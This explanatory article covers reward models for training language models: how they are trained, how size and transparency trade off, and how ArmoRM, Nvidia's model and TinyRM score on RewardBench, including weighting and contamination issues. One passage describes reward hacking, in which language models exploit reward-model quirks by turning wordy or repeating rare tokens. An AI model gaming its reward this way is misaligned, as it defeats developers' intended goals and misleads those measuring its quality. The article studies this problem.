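# Size and transparency trade-offs in reward models for language models

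## What reward models do, and what small and transparent mean

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models, because nobody can write a formula for helpfulness or tact. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the usual procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

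Most reward models output only a number, and some are very large. A developer looking for one that is cheaper to run, or one whose scores a person can check, will want to know how much accuracy they would lose. That depends a good deal on what counts as small and what counts as transparent.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks come from annotators, another AI model or an automatic check. Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one, since a rater may be sure which answer is better without knowing whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 (Zhao 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

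The Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952, connects the pairs to scores. Write c for the score of the chosen response and r for the score of the rejected one. The probability that a person prefers the chosen response is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r − c)).

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as c pulls ahead. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

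loss = −log P = log(1 + exp(r − c)).

Lambert mentions that early chatbots had trouble when a user asked how to kill a Linux process. Suppose the chosen response gives the command and the rejected one refuses on moral grounds. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, P is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. With the two scores swapped, P would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one with a strength of 1 − P, which is 0.69 for the swapped scores, 0.31 for the original scores and only 0.02 for a pair that already has a gap of 4.

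Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give exactly the same preference probability as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. More generally, Zhao proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, called the backbone. The backbone reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into activations, which are long lists of numbers that encode the text. A reward head then computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations at the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a common backbone with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the list for the last token has 4,096 entries, so the head needs only about 4,096 weights and the backbone does the rest of the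 computation.

### Where the score goes

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting version. The loop can run for thousands or millions of batches.

Developers also use the scores to filter training data. They generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keep the best and train the language model on those. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four responses each, they could keep either the top response to each prompt or the five highest-scoring responses overall. The second method keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. It compares scores across prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so an arbitrary shift in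 one prompt's scores can change how many of its responses are kept.

Best-of-n sampling skips the training. The language model writes n responses to a user's prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

To test a reward model, researchers usually measure pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, the baseline in *RM-Bench* (2024), a test built around subtle errors and differences of style. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 4. Best-of-n accuracy is stricter. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) grouped one correct response with three wrong ones in five of their six subject areas. The reward model succeeds only if it gives the correct response the highest score, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

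Scores from the two formats should not be ranked together. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, scores 95.1% on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs, and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, which sets one correct response against three wrong ones. The format explains some of the drop. If its errors were independent, a model that wins 95.1% of its pairs would beat all three wrong responses about 86% of the time. The other ten points or so presumably reflect harder material.

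*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the current language model's responses. If these differ much from the response pairs in a benchmark, the reward model's accuracy on that benchmark may be misleading.

### Why people want to see inside

The Interconnects newsletter post *Why reward models are key for alignment* shows how little a bare score explains. It gives an off-the-shelf reward model's scores for growing pieces of one sentence. "I love to" scored 2.174, "I love to walk" scored −0.385, and adding "the dog" raised the score to 2.305. A later piece, which broke off mid-question at "what do you", scored 2.377, while the complete sentence scored 1.298. Fragments are odd input for a reward model, so these jumps may not matter much for whole responses, but nothing in the output helps a reader tell whether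 they do.

Reward models have some well-known faults. One is length bias, the tendency to give longer responses higher scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to the training data, in which a longer response is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. The guide also lists the broader problem that a single score has to combine every quality of a response. A safe but unhelpful answer can therefore get the same score as a helpful but risky one.

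Such faults get worse when a language model trains against them. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a fault in the reward model, without improving in the way the developers intended. Lambert describes language models that turn wordy and confident, and others that repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model gives those tokens high scores. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, because the language model does get better at what the reward model measures. The measure itself is wrong, so the score keeps climbing during training while actual quality peaks and then falls. Developers would rather find the fault before training, and if the score has readable parts, they can check those parts for it.

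### Four kinds of transparency

A transparent reward model computes its score from parts a person can read, or supplies such parts alongside the score, while a black-box model gives no readable account of how its score arose. Researchers have tried several kinds of parts, and readers learn different things from each.

Named scores are the most familiar form of transparency. The model scores qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy separately and then combines the scores, as the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM does. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, also split the reward into human-readable concepts. Because concept labels cost money, their method selects the labels expected to be most informative. Named scores let a reader see that a response did worse than another on safety but better on helpfulness, though length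 bias can still go unnoticed within the helpfulness score.

Sparse features are learned from the network's own activations rather than chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the backbone's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and feature activity. Features mix several meanings if the activity penalty is too weak, and the list loses information if it is too strong. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. SARM, the model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), computes its reward from these features. Zhao urges caution about the names and treats the features as proposals. A name can be trusted when changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the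 way one would expect from the name.

Prompt-based routing uses a mixture of experts: several scoring heads, the experts, and a router that reads the prompt and decides how much each expert counts. The score is

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where s₁ is the first expert's score for the response, w₁ is the weight the router gives that expert, and the weights add up to 1. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained five experts on questions from online forums. They labelled each expert afterwards, by the commonest category among the 50 prompts that gave it the most weight. For a question about letting crushed garlic rest before cooking, the router gave 0.877 to the cooking expert and 0.123 to an academic one, perhaps because the question asks about a chemical reaction. If those experts scored a response at 2.0 and −1.0 (made-up figures), the reward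 would be 0.877 × 2.0 − 0.123 × 1.0, or about 1.63. The weights show which expert dominated. They do not show what in the response raised that expert's score.

Generative judges are language models that compare or grade responses by writing text, which lets them give reasons for their verdicts. Their criteria are often written out too, as a rubric. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, rates written critiques as easier to interpret than plain scores. They are easier to read, but it is less clear whether they explain the verdict. In *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the judge follows a list of criteria that starts with safety and accuracy, and the prompt forbids it to consider length. Reinforcement learning then gives +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The reward does not depend on whether the written reflection states the real reasons for the verdict.

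The readable part of a reward model often depends on an opaque backbone. Named scores, sparse features and routing weights are all computed from the activations of a large, unreadable network, and a similar network generates a judge model's sentences. A developer may learn that a response scored low on accuracy but still not know what in the text lowered the score.

### Four meanings of size

Size usually means total parameters, which largely determine how much memory a reward model needs. Memory is scarce because, in the most elaborate form of reinforcement learning that Lambert covers, the reward model runs alongside three other models: the language model being trained, a frozen copy of it, and a model that estimates future reward. The smallest model in *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) has 400 million parameters and competes on reasoning and safety with models more than 175 times larger.

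A reward model may use only some of its parameters to compute each score. Some language models send each token through only a few of their internal blocks. A reward head can also take its input from a middle layer of the backbone, so the later layers don't need to run.

The number of trained parameters can be tiny. Wang and colleagues froze a backbone of 3 billion parameters and trained only the experts and the router. The backbone's activations have 3,072 entries at each token, so five experts have roughly 15,000 weights in total, not counting the router's. This small count makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the frozen backbone was already a strong reward model.

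Models also differ in how many tokens they write per judgment, which parameter counts don't measure. A model with a reward head reads the text once and writes nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B, a generative judge, writes about 900 tokens per judgment on RewardBench and about 1,100 on RM-Bench. *Think Twice* (2025) timed several models on the same two graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model with a reward head took 0.015 seconds per judgment, while an 8-billion-parameter judge took 9.5 seconds, over 600 times as long. A 32-billion-parameter judge took 10.3 seconds.

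*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) isolates the effect of length by comparing two judges with 8 billion parameters each. One reasons in ordinary text and the other in compressed internal steps. When both had to produce exactly 50 steps, their running times differed by less than 2%. When both could stop on their own, with nine votes per judgment, the compressed judge was about seven times faster. However, its steps are not text, so a reader needs a separate procedure to interpret them.

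Scoring 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts requires 300,000 scores. Computed one after another, they take 75 minutes at 0.015 seconds each and 33 days at 9.5 seconds each. These figures are only a rough guide, because real systems work in parallel and judges that compare responses need a different number of calls. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects comparisons in which judges use from about 5 to about 1,100 times as much time or as many tokens as score-only models. *Think Twice* argues that the delay often matters less than it seems, because reward quality is the bottleneck in many training pipelines and scoring can run alongside other work.

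CAMEL, a 14-billion-parameter reward model, first gives a one-token verdict and then writes a reflection only if its confidence in that verdict is low. Its average score across three benchmarks is 76.8% if it never reflects, 81.1% if it reflects only when confidence is low, and 82.9% if it always reflects. Reflecting selectively takes less compute than always reflecting, but it is less transparent because the confident verdicts come without reasons.

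### Every combination exists

Size and transparency vary independently. Counting by total parameters, there are reward models in all four corners:

| | Black-box | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Small | TinyRM, 400 million parameters | SARM, 4 billion, sparse features |
| Large | INF-ORM-Llama3.1, 70 billion | J1-Llama, 70 billion, written reasons |

Neither size nor transparency alone determines a reward model's accuracy. In *RM-Bench*, Nvidia's model with 340 billion parameters averages 69.5%, while two models with 8 billion average 70.0% and 69.0%. Size seems to help judges that write out their reasons. In Zhu and colleagues' average of three benchmarks, J1-Llama scores 78.7% with 70 billion parameters and 67.0% with 8 billion. INF-ORM, which gives no reasons, scores 79.7% on the same average.

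On RewardBench 2, SARM scores 73.8% and INF-ORM scores 76.5%. This 2.7-point gap combines any effect of transparency with the effects of a 66-billion-parameter difference in size and whatever else the two teams did differently. To measure how much transparency reduces accuracy, researchers need to compare both designs using the same backbone and training data.

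## ArmoRM: an 8-billion-parameter model with named scores

The claim that a small, interpretable reward model can match a much larger one goes back to ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that rates responses on 19 named qualities. On 29 May 2024, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) announced that it ranked first on RewardBench, then the only benchmark made for reward models. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B reward model, which has over 40 times as many parameters, narrowly overtook it two weeks later. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the paper on ArmoRM, reports scores of 89.0 for ArmoRM, 89.3 for the Nvidia model, and 83.6 for the black-box Bradley–Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone.

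On these figures, having readable parts doesn't lower a model's score, and 332 billion extra parameters raise it by 0.3 points. But the three models had different training data, and the 0.3-point gap depends on how RewardBench combines its category scores.

### Nineteen ratings on a frozen backbone

Some preference datasets start out as ratings. In UltraFeedback, for instance, GPT-4 rated each response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave an overall score. Developers usually turn such ratings into preference pairs by marking the higher-rated response as chosen, so a pair rated 5 and 1 looks the same as a pair rated 3 and 2. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained ArmoRM on the ratings themselves to keep that information.

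The ArmoRM team took about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets. Five of the 19 qualities the model scores come from HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset about code. One is a safety label, and the last three are general quality grades. The team put all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 but did not merge qualities with similar names. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings came from 200 annotators in the United States, while UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4 with a different rubric. ArmoRM therefore has two helpfulness scores, which can differ.

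Write h for the backbone's 4,096 activations at the last token of the response. Each quality has its own list of 4,096 weights, and its score is the weighted sum

rᵢ = wᵢ · h.

Training fits the weights by minimising the average squared difference between rᵢ and the recorded rating. Most examples have ratings for only a few qualities, so the loss skips the missing ratings. The paper's general formula allows the backbone to change too, but the team froze it, which turns the problem into ordinary linear regression with about 78,000 weights. After saving the activations once, the team could fit these weights on a CPU.

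ArmoRM's backbone came from FsfairX, a Llama 3 reward model that a team with some of the same members had trained on preference pairs. Its activations were therefore already good at separating better responses from worse ones before ArmoRM added named scores.

### Taking verbosity out of the other scores

Most of the 19 scores go up when a response gets wordier, so any weighted average of them would reward length. The team subtracted a share of the verbosity score v from each of the others:

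rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢv.

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. Wordier responses therefore had no overall tendency to rank higher or lower by the corrected score.

This holds on average and for one dataset. On prompts unlike UltraFeedback's, corrected scores might still be too high for wordy responses, or too low for responses that need to be long. The correction also relies on the model's own estimate of verbosity, so an error in that estimate affects every other score.

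### A gate that reads the prompt

A single number still has to come out at the end. Fixed weights would be too rigid, in the team's view, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with a maths problem. ArmoRM instead uses prompt-based routing, with a gate that weights the corrected scores:

reward = g₁r₁′ + g₂r₂′ + … + g₁₉r₁₉′.

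The gate is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. It takes the backbone's activations at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This adds almost no computation, because the backbone has to process the prompt before the response anyway. The gate has roughly 6.3 million parameters, about 80 times as many as are used to produce the 19 scores, and they are no easier to interpret than the backbone's.

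To train the gate, the team froze everything else and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to about a million preference pairs from ten datasets. Since the scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, two responses may differ by only 0.03, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a preference probability of 50.7%. The team therefore multiplied all rewards by a trainable number β, which starts at 100. With β at 100, the same gap becomes 3, for a probability of 95%. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how responses rank, so β doesn't affect pairwise accuracy. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report in their November 2024 version that training the gate took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

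### One score, worked through

The announcement includes ArmoRM's output for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and a response that just lists nine words. On HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4, ArmoRM predicted 2.8 for helpfulness, 2.9 for correctness and 1.3 for verbosity. The human ratings were 3, 3 and 2. On the model's internal scale, the three predictions were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.36.

To keep the sum short, suppose that the gate gives 0.6 to helpfulness, 0.4 to correctness and nothing to the other qualities, and that λ is 0.3 for both (made-up figures). Then

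- corrected helpfulness = 0.66 − 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.552
- corrected correctness = 0.67 − 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.562
- reward = 0.6 × 0.552 + 0.4 × 0.562 = 0.556.

A wordier response might score 0.70 for helpfulness, 0.68 for correctness and 0.60 for verbosity. Without the correction, it would beat the short list by 0.692 to 0.664. With the correction, its reward is 0.512 and the short list wins.

The same reward can be written as 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × correctness − 0.3 × verbosity. Verbosity has a negative weight here even though the gate can only produce positive ones. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report the weights for the "beautiful" prompt in this form. The largest in magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. It is strange for code complexity to have the largest weight in a question about synonyms, which suggests that the names may not quite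 match what the scores measure.

### What goes into a RewardBench score

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) presents RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in five categories. The first four contain 2,985 pairs, most of them adapted from existing test sets and checked by hand. The fifth, Prior Sets, collects the test data of older preference datasets.

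| Category | Pairs | Weight | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 1 | A strong model's answer against a weak model's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 1 | Two well-written answers, one of which misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | 1 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a useful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 1 | A correct solution or program against a faulty one |
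| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | 0.5 | Whatever annotators preferred in four older datasets |

The overall score is the weighted average

score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5.

Because the first four categories count equally, one Chat pair has about four times the influence of one Reasoning pair. Within Reasoning, the 447 maths pairs count as much as the 984 code pairs. Lambert's team halved the weight of Prior Sets because the labels are noisy and the tasks are poorly defined.

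The team also tried to keep length from giving away the answer by designing RewardBench so that chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. A model that penalizes verbosity, as ArmoRM and Nvidia's model both do, should do well under those conditions. Neither model's team reports a run without the penalty, so its effect on their scores is unknown.

### The gap under other weights

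The table gives the category scores of the main models, with the published total and the plain average of the first four categories.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Published score | Without Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
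| Nvidia's Llama 3 70B | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM with fixed weights, 8B | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Bradley–Terry model (FsfairX), 8B | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 | 84.7 |

Without Prior Sets, Nvidia's lead over ArmoRM grows from 0.3 to 1.2 points, because ArmoRM's 6.9-point advantage on Prior Sets had offset most of the gap. The two models would tie if Prior Sets had a weight of about 0.7, and ArmoRM would win by 0.4 points if it had full weight. ArmoRM would also win, by about half a point, if Prior Sets were left out and the other four categories were weighted by their number of pairs, since nearly half of those pairs are in Reasoning. The order of the two models therefore depends on how the categories are weighted.

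Chance could also explain these differences. If we treat the pairs as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two four-category averages is around 0.8 points. The 0.3-point gap is well within that, and even 1.2 points is only weak evidence of a real difference.

The category scores are more informative than either total. Nvidia's model leads by 10.3 points on Chat Hard, about four standard errors. ArmoRM gets 23% of the Chat Hard pairs wrong, and Nvidia's model gets 13% wrong. Of the 456 pairs, 319 are adversarial pairs from a test called LLMBar, in which the rejected response answers a slightly different question but may be fluent and well organised. ArmoRM's accuracy on the four adversarial subsets ranges from 66% to 77%, compared with 93% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs. ArmoRM leads by 3.6 points on Reasoning, and the models differ by about a point or less on Chat and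 Safety.

Which category matters most depends on the use. In *HelpSteer2*, the paper on the Nvidia model's training data, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that Chat Hard is probably the most relevant category for improving a language model that is already good, because both of its responses to a prompt will usually be decent. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument seems right. A reward model that can tell a strong answer from a weak one, but not a good answer from a subtly wrong one, will not be much help late in training.

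### The giant had named scores too

People often cite the 89.0 and 89.3 as a contest between a readable model and an opaque one. But Nvidia's model also computes its reward from named scores. Its head has five outputs, for the same five qualities as HelpSteer, and the reward on RewardBench is

0.30 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity.

These weights are the same for every prompt, which arguably makes the larger model's final step easier to read than ArmoRM's. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) justifies the design with reasoning similar to ArmoRM's, that predicting several ratings separates real helpfulness from irrelevant traits, such as length, better than learning from pairs does.

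Wang, Dong and colleagues searched in steps of 0.01 for the five weights that did best on RewardBench, which is a mild form of training on the test. With the helpfulness score alone, the model would lose 1.0 point, and its four-category average would fall to about 91.0, close to ArmoRM's 90.8. ArmoRM's gate got its weights from separate preference data.

The two models differ as much in training data as in size. The Nvidia model trained on about 10,000 pairs of responses, with at least three human annotators rating each response. ArmoRM's dataset was far larger, and a good part of it came from GPT-4. Experiments by Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest how much data can matter. They trained the same Llama 3 70B backbone on four datasets in turn, and its four-category average was 66.1 with the original HelpSteer, 73.9 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 79.1 with Open Assistant and 88.8 with HelpSteer2,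 a range of 22.7 points. With the HelpSteer2 data, going from 70 to 340 billion parameters added 3.2 points, but the larger backbone also came from a different model family.

Outside Chat Hard, ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters and a lot of varied training data, came close to a 340-billion-parameter model trained on a small, carefully built dataset. It also beat the 70-billion-parameter model by 2.0 points when Prior Sets is excluded. But the models on both sides have readable parts, so the comparison doesn't measure how transparency affects accuracy.

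### Where the 5.4 points over the backbone come from

The comparison with FsfairX looks much closer to a matched one, because ArmoRM uses the same network, frozen, but produces named scores where FsfairX is a black box. Wang, Xiong and colleagues take the 5.4-point improvement as evidence for their design. However, ArmoRM's head was also trained on 585,000 rated examples and a million preference pairs after the backbone's training had ended, and an opaque head might have improved as much with the same data.

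In an ablation in the published version, Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced the gate with 19 fixed weights, learned in the same setup as the gate. The fixed-weight model scores 84.9, only 1.3 points above FsfairX. The remaining 4.1 points of ArmoRM's lead over FsfairX come from letting the weights vary with the prompt. Nearly all of that gain is on Chat Hard, where the gate adds 14.5 points, and on Reasoning, where it adds 4.8. The gate lowers the Chat score by 2.5 points.

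In the fixed-weight version, each of the 19 scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 activations. The verbosity correction subtracts one such sum from another, and the fixed weights add the results together, so the whole head reduces to a single weighted sum of activations, just like an ordinary reward head. A black-box head on the same activations could therefore express anything the fixed-weight version can. The fixed-weight version's 1.3-point gain must come from the training, including the extra data, and not from the readable form being more expressive.

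The gate adds power by letting the direction used to measure quality vary with the prompt, but this doesn't require named scores. Isolating the effect of the names would take a control model with the same gate, frozen backbone and preference pairs, but with 19 scores that have no assigned meanings. If this control scored 90, the names would have lowered accuracy by a point, whereas a score of 88 would mean that the ratings behind the names had helped. The ArmoRM team did not train such a model, so the effect of its transparency on accuracy remains unknown.

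### The maths pairs may have a shortcut

The maths pairs account for about 2.3 of the 5.4 points that ArmoRM gains over FsfairX. In the detailed results from Lambert and colleagues, accuracy on maths rises from 77.9% for FsfairX to 98.7% for ArmoRM, while average accuracy on code rises only from 95% to 96%. The maths improvement has a large effect because maths counts for half of the Reasoning score, even though it makes up under a third of the Reasoning pairs.

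It is doubtful how much of this reflects mathematical ability. In these pairs, the chosen response is a reference solution written by a person and the rejected one is a wrong solution written by a language model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the human style. Other models' results suggest that many do something like this. An OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters gets 95.1% of the maths pairs right but about 60% of the code pairs. Another OpenAssistant model gets only 4.3% on maths. Random guessing would score about 50%, so 4.3% means that the model consistently prefers the wrong kind of text. GPT-4o, which is far better at mathematics than any of these small models, gets 72.5%. Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of the reasoning pairs may contain misleading correlations.

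ArmoRM could have learned the cue from its training data. According to the paper's appendix, the gate was trained on data that include 80,000 pairs from the second phase of PRM800K. RewardBench took its faulty maths solutions from the same dataset. It is unclear from the appendix whether any problems occur in both, and there may be no direct leak. Still, ArmoRM's 3.6-point lead over Nvidia's model on Reasoning is weaker evidence of better judgment than it appears. HelpSteer2 has no comparable maths data, and its makers filtered out prompts containing code because their annotators could not judge them.

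### Training data and the Prior Sets

Prior Sets averages four datasets: Anthropic Helpful, Anthropic HHH, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) and OpenAI's summarisation data. ArmoRM's appendix lists 93,000 pairs from SHP and 157,000 from HH-RLHF, which is the source of Anthropic Helpful. So for two of the four datasets, ArmoRM's gate trained on data from the same source as the test. There is no sign that it trained on the test pairs themselves, but a model can still learn patterns specific to a dataset from its training portion, such as those caused by which forum readers vote or what instructions the annotators got.

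The scores on the individual datasets fit this explanation. On SHP, ArmoRM scores 74.7%, while the GPT-4 models that Lambert and colleagues tested score about 67%. On the summarisation data, which is not in ArmoRM's list, it scores 65.0% and the GPT-4 models score between 66% and 68%. If ArmoRM had also scored 67% on SHP, its overall score would have been about 0.2 points lower, a small drop but equal to most of the published gap to Nvidia's model.

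Wang, Dong and colleagues leave Prior Sets out of their main results, partly because of this advantage. They also note that even models trained on the matching data cannot get past 70% on some of the datasets, which points to errors in the labels, and that several developers never reported Prior Sets scores. Leaving the category out favours their own model, but it is the fairer choice for this pair of models, and the 1.2-point gap is a better summary than the 0.3-point gap.

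### RewardBench prompts in public training data

The four main categories later developed a similar problem. In autumn 2024, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Skywork AI released a collection of 80,000 preference pairs, far smaller than most, and two reward models trained on it. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert then reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that some of the pairs used prompts from the benchmark.

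Lambert searched for RewardBench prompts that shared a run of at least seven words with a prompt in Skywork's data. There were 673, or 23% of the four main categories, and they were spread very unevenly:

| Part of RewardBench | Overlapping prompts | Share of its pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, maths | 233 | 52% |
| Reasoning, code | 297 | 30% |
| Chat | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 65 | 9% |

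The overlap seems to have been accidental. Part of Skywork's collection came from Magpie, a method that gives a language model, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an empty chat template and lets it fill in the user's request. natolambert thinks it likely that Meta had trained the model on some of the overlapping prompts, so that it reproduced them from memory instead of generating new ones. Some of RewardBench's prompts had come from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

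The 23% figure probably overstates the problem. The search compared only prompts, so a match doesn't mean that the benchmark's chosen and rejected responses also leaked. A shared run of seven words can also be boilerplate. The code category repeats 164 exercises in six programming languages, with 44 to 53 matches in each, so the 297 code matches may well come from about 50 exercises. Even so, training on half of the maths questions, with whatever answers, gives a model an advantage that isn't visible in its score.

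Lambert published a cleaned copy of the data and flagged leaderboard models known to have trained on the original. Skywork also issued a corrected version, v0.2. According to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, v0.2 leaves out the samples that share long word sequences with RewardBench, and the first release was only labelled v0.1 afterwards. Anyone comparing reward models trained on "the Skywork data" needs to check which version each one used.

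None of this affects ArmoRM directly, since it came out months before Skywork's collection and its appendix lists no Magpie data. But this does make ArmoRM's 89.0 hard to compare with the higher RewardBench scores of many later models. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected new prompts from people instead of reusing those of earlier tests. ArmoRM scores 66.5% on it.

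## TinyRM and Skywork-Reward-V2: small models that are not transparent

ArmoRM performed nearly as well as a reward model over 40 times its size, but its 8 billion parameters are still a lot for a service that scores dozens of draft answers to every question. Two projects from 2025 produced much smaller models. TinyRM has 400 million parameters, and the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model has 600 million. Both are black-box models, so they show how small a reward model can be when its developers don't also require it to be interpretable.

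### Filling in a blank

Most language models learn to predict the next token, so a token's activations depend only on the text before it. A masked language model instead learns to fill in hidden words using the text before and after them. Such models aren't built to write long answers, but they are good at understanding text for their size. For TinyRM, Sarah Pan started from ModernBERT, a masked model with versions of 150 and 400 million parameters.

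*Tiny Reward Models* turns each preference pair into a fill-in question. The input starts with an instruction, such as "Which response is safer?", followed by the two responses, labelled 0 and 1. It ends with a sentence about which choice is better, with the number left blank. The number with the higher probability in the blank is the verdict, and training raises the probability of the correct one. Pan also tried an ordinary reward head and a version that labelled every token as belonging to a chosen or rejected response, but both did worse.

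Pan froze some of the lower layers to preserve the network's existing knowledge of language. For reasoning, she also used DoRA, a method that trains a compact correction to the weights instead of the full weights. This worked better than training the full weights, which suggests that the network already had much of the reasoning ability.

### Three small specialists against 70 billion parameters

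Pan trained separate models for three parts of RewardBench and one model for all three. The table compares their accuracy with that of some other models. In the table, Chat combines RewardBench's Chat and Chat Hard categories.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
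| TinyRM, one model for everything, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Nvidia's Llama 3 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The Nvidia model, the 70-billion-parameter one that ArmoRM beat, computes its reward from named scores, so the small model is the opaque one in this comparison. TinyRM's 0.6-point lead on Reasoning could be due to chance, but even a tie is impressive for such a small model. TinyRM trails by 3.5 points on Safety and 10.9 on Chat.

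The Reasoning result may depend on the same shortcut in the maths pairs as ArmoRM's, and Pan doesn't report maths and code separately. The OpenAssistant model gets 38.5% on Reasoning, well below chance. The 53-point gap between two models of the same size suggests that training matters a great deal here, though some of what models learn in training may be the shortcut.

Training may also explain part of the weakness on Chat. When Pan began by training the network on one pass through ordinary conversations, its Chat accuracy rose to 83.9%. Many larger backbones have had such training before they become reward models.

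The overall score of 86.4 is an average across three specialist models, with RewardBench's category labels determining which one handles each pair. A real system would have to choose the specialist itself, which is difficult when a request fits more than one category. For example, a request for a script that tracks an ex-partner's phone involves both coding and safety. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all the data scores only 75.6, lower than the 150-million-parameter specialists. Pan tried to combine the specialists into one good model by averaging their weights, but this failed.

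A model with 400 million parameters may still be large enough to be a general reward model, because the single model's losses could have come from its training. It was trained without DoRA, and it lost most on Reasoning, where DoRA had helped the specialist. It was also trained on about 280,000 pairs, while Skywork's 600-million-parameter model had 26 million and scores 85.2 on RewardBench without any specialists.

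### How merging the chat categories raises the average

Without Prior Sets, Chat and Chat Hard together make up half of RewardBench's total score. Pan merged them with a weighted average and then averaged the result with the other two category scores, which reduces their share to a third.

The merged score also depends on how Chat and Chat Hard are weighted. Nvidia's model scores 91.3 on Chat and 80.3 on Chat Hard, so its merged score of 89.7 implies a weight of about 85% on Chat, the easier category. Claude's separate scores, 96.4 and 74.0 in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), imply the same weight. Weighting by the number of pairs would give Chat only 44%.

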